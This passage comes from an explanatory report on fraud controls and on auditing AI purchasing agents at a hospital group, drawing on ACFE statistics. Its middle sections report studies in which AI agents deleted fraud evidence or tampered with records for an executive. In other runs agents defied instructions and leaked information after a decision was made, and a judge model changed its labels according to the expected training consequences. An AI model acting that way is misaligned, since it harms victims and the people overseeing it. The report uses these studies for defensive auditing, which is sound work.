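Catching 18 of 20 errors is a rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Clerks with a true catch rate of only 69% would catch 18 or more out of 20 about 3% of the time, so the group can't rule out that its clerks miss nearly a third of such errors.

A perfect score also leaves some doubt. The formula for random checks of summaries applies here too, and the table shows the miss rate at which a perfect score would occur only 5% of the time.

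| Planted errors, all caught | The true miss rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

For 20 or more trials, dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

Small tests are much better at showing that a control is weak than at showing that it is strong. When 19 of 20 false applications succeed, the true success rate for similar applications is very probably above 75%. This estimate assumes the 20 were typical of some larger group. GAO calls its testing illustrative and doesn't generalize from it to everyone enrolled.

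The hospital group could reach 60 trials in a year by planting 12 errors at each of its five hospitals, but the combined result could hide a problem at one of them. If staff caught 57 of the 60 errors, the overall detection rate would be 95%. But if all three misses came from one hospital, the rate there would be 75%.

Measuring an improvement takes even more trials. To show reliably that a new procedure raised the catch rate from 80% to 90%, the group would need about 200 planted errors before the change and 200 after it. That is too many for most organizations. They will usually learn more by spending an afternoon finding out how each missed error got through.

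All these numbers apply only to the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. A real manipulator might choose a subtler one.

### How organizations discover real frauds

The largest collection of figures on real frauds comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body. For its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), fraud examiners described 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded their own employers. The median loss was $104,000, and the median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

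Organizations discovered 43% of the frauds through tips. Internal audit found 15%, management review 13% and automated monitoring only 3%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Tips from employees exposed about 24% of all the frauds, more than internal audit and automated monitoring combined.

The median loss was $55,000 for frauds by one person, $125,000 for those by two people and $324,000 for those by three or more. The median duration was 12 months in all three groups, so larger groups took money faster. Accomplices can defeat a control that requires two signatures, which may explain part of the difference. Another possible explanation is that large frauds need more people.

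The examiners named one main weakness in each case. In 33% the organization lacked the necessary controls, in 19% somebody overrode them, and in 18% managers didn't review the work. Examiners blamed a lack of independent checks or audits in only 4%. Such checks may matter more often than that, because a case with no controls at all would also have had no independent check. Still, many organizations have more basic problems than three approvals that rely on the same source.

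The ACFE also compared organizations that had a particular control with those that did not.

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Duration with it | Duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Active data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
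| Job rotation or compulsory vacation | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |

Median losses were 49% to 55% lower with these controls, but this doesn't show that introducing surprise audits would halve an organization's losses.

### Why these are not measured effects

The same data give a reason for caution. Organizations with a code of conduct had a median loss of $100,000, compared with $200,000 for those without one. A document that most employees read once is unlikely to halve the cost of fraud. Organizations with a code probably differ in other ways, such as their size, their accounting systems and how seriously their managers take fraud. The same is likely true of organizations that use surprise audits, which 52% of organizations with at least 100 employees used, compared with 16% of smaller ones.

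The ACFE asked each examiner for the single largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and it accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who did it. Its data therefore leave out unsolved cases and most small ones, as well as the undetected and prevented frauds that all fraud records omit.

Comparing the median loss per fraud can make a good control look harmful. Suppose an organization would suffer five frauds, costing $10,000, $10,000, $20,000, $100,000 and $200,000. If a control prevents the three smallest, total losses fall from $340,000 to $300,000, but the median loss rises from $20,000 to $150,000.

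The ACFE mostly describes anti-fraud controls as "associated with" lower losses, which is accurate, but in places it goes further and says they reduced losses. It also states that employees with fraud training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, based on the fact that 71% of the employees who did so had received training. But 67% of the organizations offered training, so most employees who submitted tips would have had it even if it had no effect. Allowing for this, employee tips were only about 1.2 times as common where staff had training.

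The four controls are still sensible choices. Each one makes somebody look at work that the person doing it did not expect them to see, which should shorten a fraud. But the group shouldn't put the 50% figure in a budget request.

### When AI agents replace the people who report

If employees' tips expose about a quarter of known frauds, replacing employees with AI agents could remove an important safeguard that does not appear on organization charts. This is an inference, since the ACFE did not study organizations that had done this.

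Suppose five employees handle a purchase and each has a 20% chance of noticing and reporting a problem. If they act independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If three of them are replaced by AI agents that never report anything, the chance falls to 36%.

Colleagues would also lose some of the clues they now rely on. In 84% of the ACFE's cases, the perpetrator had shown at least one behavioral warning sign. The most common, at 39%, was living beyond their means, a sign that a manipulated AI purchasing agent would not show.

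Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, raises a related concern about political power. People who seize power illegitimately have historically needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them. AI could remove this check by doing that work instead. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have required, and to refuse to help. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to a manager who once needed a bookkeeper to keep quiet but could now use AI instead.

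But AI agents might report wrongdoing themselves. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested this with 16 models in January 2026. Each model played an agent that monitored employees' messages at an invented company, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. In the scenario, an employee found evidence of fraud, went to confront the chief executive and then wrote to a colleague that he was trapped and bleeding in the basement. The chief executive told the agent to delete the employee's messages.

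Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each model. In 105 of the 160 runs, or 66%, the agent deleted evidence. In 39 it refused but did nothing more, and in 16 it tried to raise the alarm. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to raise the alarm in all ten of its runs, while twelve models never did. Calling for help for the injured man also counted as raising the alarm, so the 16 runs don't measure how often agents would report the fraud.

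Later models have varied just as much. In a scenario by Lynch and colleagues, the founder of a failing company asked an agent to help hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 of its runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did, but a model that never tampered in 20 runs could still have a true rate of about 14%. The researchers also searched for scenarios that made models fail and adjusted them against particular models, so the results are no basis for ranking suppliers.

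Some agents went to the other extreme. In one run, GPT-5.5 first helped the founder, then found stronger evidence of fraud and reported it to the lawyer handling the closure. After the founder told it to stop, it warned the investors. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *This is AI out of control* (2026) describes another of the team's simulations, in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked at a fictional version of Anthropic that was about to release a model despite a failed safety test. The chief executive reviewed the evidence and decided to proceed. Claude told him it respected his decision, then tried to alert outside researchers and helped a junior employee leak the information.

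Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. The agent's instructions did tell it to do the right thing even when that was hard. But the simulation raises the practical question, which Aengus Lynch put to the Bureau, of who is accountable when an agent leaks something nobody asked it to leak.

Developers mostly don't want their models to act as whistleblowers. According to Lynch and colleagues, under OpenAI's published rules its models should refuse illegal requests but should not enforce laws or morality themselves. Anthropic asks Claude to raise concerns or decline to continue. It points out that an agent may lack context, that a mistake could repeat across many conversations, and that someone might feed the agent false evidence to provoke it. A losing bidder, for example, could plant forged documents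 to make the hospital group's agent accuse the winner.

An organization that wants reports from its agents therefore has to design a channel for them. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents report first to internal compliance, then escalate to an independent auditor and then a regulator. An agent could skip internal compliance only in urgent cases. Someone would check each report for consistency and evidence before treating it as protected whistleblowing, and would guard against false reports. The proposal is a sketch that the researchers have not tested, and it covers only wrongdoing by the organization that makes or deploys the agent.

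The hospital group could let each agent report concerns to internal audit, but not to anyone outside. An auditor would treat a report like any other tip and look for evidence the agent did not supply. The group can plant errors to test whether its agents ever use the channel. If the three agents in the earlier example share a model that reports one problem in ten, and all three succeed or fail together, the chance of a report rises only from 36% to 42%.

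People remain the better source of tips for now. The group should keep at least one person handling original documents on each high-priority decision path. It should also make reporting easy for outsiders, because customers and vendors supplied almost a third of the tips in the ACFE's data, and a company still has both after it automates its purchasing. Among people who used a formal channel, 46% used an online form, 34% email and 23% a telephone hotline, so it makes sense to offer more than one channel.

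### Signs of distortion across many decisions

A decision may look fine on its own even when a year of decisions shows a pattern of distortion. An assessor with access to the records can look for such patterns.

| Pattern | Where to look | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes or errors usually favor one party | Winners of past contests, and who gained from each mistake | That party really is better, or submits more bids |
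| Nobody recorded the options that lost early | Invitations, early drafts and search results | Staff tidied the file afterwards |
| Several opinions depend on one source | The documents that each adviser opened | Only one good source exists |
| Doubts disappear from one side's claims but not the other's | Successive drafts of the same briefing | One side had stronger evidence |
| Late corrections always help the same party | The edit history in the week before each decision | That party's bid contained more mistakes |

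Missing records are the hardest of these to notice. If the hospital group's files list three bidders for every contract, the assessor can ask suppliers which contracts they inquired about and compare their answers with the files.

Most of these patterns could also come from ordinary bias, in people or in AI. Four comparisons help to distinguish manipulation from that bias, though none proves intent.

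The assessor can check whether the agent favors a characteristic of North's bids or North itself. An agent that favors long bids will help every supplier that writes them. If North keeps winning with short bids while other suppliers lose with them, a preference for long bids doesn't explain North's advantage.

Errors that cluster in close contests can also be a sign of manipulation. Someone who wants to change outcomes has no reason to distort a contest that their favorite would win or lose anyway. Careless mistakes, though, should be about as common in lopsided contests as in close ones. Suppose a review of 200 old comparisons finds 16 that contain an error, and eight of those are among the 40 closest contests. If the errors were careless, only about three of them should be among those 40, and the chance of finding eight or more would be less than 1%. Close contests may involve more complicated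 bids, which could lead to more careless mistakes, so the assessor should check for that before drawing a conclusion.

An organization can compare work that an agent or employee knew would be reviewed with work they didn't expect anyone to check. An ordinary bias should appear in both, so a distortion that appears only when they expected no check suggests that someone or something is avoiding detection.

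An assessor can also test an AI agent by keeping the evidence the same and changing what the agent believes its answer will be used for. Lynch and colleagues had AI models read records in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and label that model compliant or non-compliant. The correct label was always non-compliant. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time when told that developers would use non-compliant examples to train such behavior away, and 3% of the time when told that they would train away compliant behavior instead.

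The records were identical, so the difference came from the consequences the judge expected its label to have. The researchers had chosen cases that Claude models tend to care about, and models from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels. The hospital group could still easily use the method by rerunning an old comparison twice, telling the agent once that the top bidder will win a contract and once that the top bidder will be barred from the next one. If the ranking changes with the consequence, the agent is responding to that consequence and not just reading the bids with a bias.

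An assessor who searches long enough will probably find something suspicious, even if every supplier is honest. If an assessor tests 20 honest suppliers, and each has a 5% chance of looking unusually lucky, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. An assessor who finds a pattern in last year's decisions should check whether it continues in this year's before accusing anyone.

### Responding to a suspected distortion

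Suppose the committee has chosen North for the $2.4 million supply contract, and on Friday the purchasing office will send the letter ending the old contract. On Wednesday, South's sales manager calls to ask why the rejection notice lists South's price as $180,000 more than it bid. The original bid confirms the lower price. The AI agent's comparison gave the wrong figure, the committee member who read the bids missed the error, and the finance manager had checked only North's prices. Nobody knows yet whether the error was accidental or deliberate, but the group can respond without knowing.

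**Stopping pending actions.** The purchasing office puts the letter and the new contract on hold. If money had already left, someone would call the bank immediately, since 56% of the organizations in the ACFE's cases recovered nothing and only 15% recovered everything. Even a late hold can save the whole sum, as it did when the operations department at the New York bank stopped a transfer.

The group also removes the agent's ability to send messages, place orders and edit files, but doesn't delete or update it. Staff then have to place its 6,000 small reorders a year themselves, which is about 24 each working day, or two hours' work at five minutes each. The group should practice this during an exercise, because managers will hesitate to suspend an agent if the wards might run out of gloves.

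**Preserving the records.** Before interviewing anyone, a person outside the purchasing team copies the bids, every draft of the comparison, the agent's instructions and the logs to storage that neither the team nor the agent can change. Perpetrators altered electronic files in 28% of the ACFE's cases and deleted or withheld them in 17%. The agent should not collect its own records. The group also asks the agent's vendor to keep the same version of the model available, since investigators may need to rerun it.

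**Two people who took no part in the first decision rebuild it from original sources.** They ask all three bidders to resend their bids directly to them. They compare the bids using the weights the committee had set in advance, without using the suspect agent or opening its comparison. The outside evidence on North's deliveries and certificate is still usable because it came from other customers and the certifying body.

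Only then do they compare their version with the agent's and list every difference. They might find that South should have won, or that North still wins, but by a smaller margin. Even if the result is the same, the committee should vote again using the correct figures, and the group still has to find out how the wrong price got into the comparison.

**Reviewing related decisions.** The same agent, instructions or people may have distorted other contracts. The group should list the contracts that may be affected using its payment records and signed contracts, not the agent's own history, which may be incomplete. It could recheck a random sample of the small reorders and every large comparison made since an independent check last confirmed the agent's work.

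Anthropic had a similar task in 2026, when it looked for cases where its models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. It used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts and announced three incidents on July 30. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Searching the records a second way can find what the first search left out, so the hospital group might have one person work from payments and another from suppliers' complaints.

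The group tells the people affected, here the committee and all three bidders, what was wrong, what it doesn't yet know and when it will write again. It should also tell the company that sells the agent, because other customers may have the same problem. If somebody forged a document or altered the agent, the group's lawyers should consider going to the police. Organizations referred 54% of the ACFE's cases to law enforcement, and of those that did not refer a case, 35% cited fear of bad publicity.

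South's sales manager should also learn what the call uncovered. People who report a problem and hear nothing may not bother the next time.

Although this step comes last, anyone who can still prevent harm needs to be told immediately. The current supplier should hear on Wednesday that the hospitals may need its deliveries for longer, before it promises the stock to someone else. If the error had concerned the sterility of gowns already on the wards, the surgeons would need a call before anyone copied any files.
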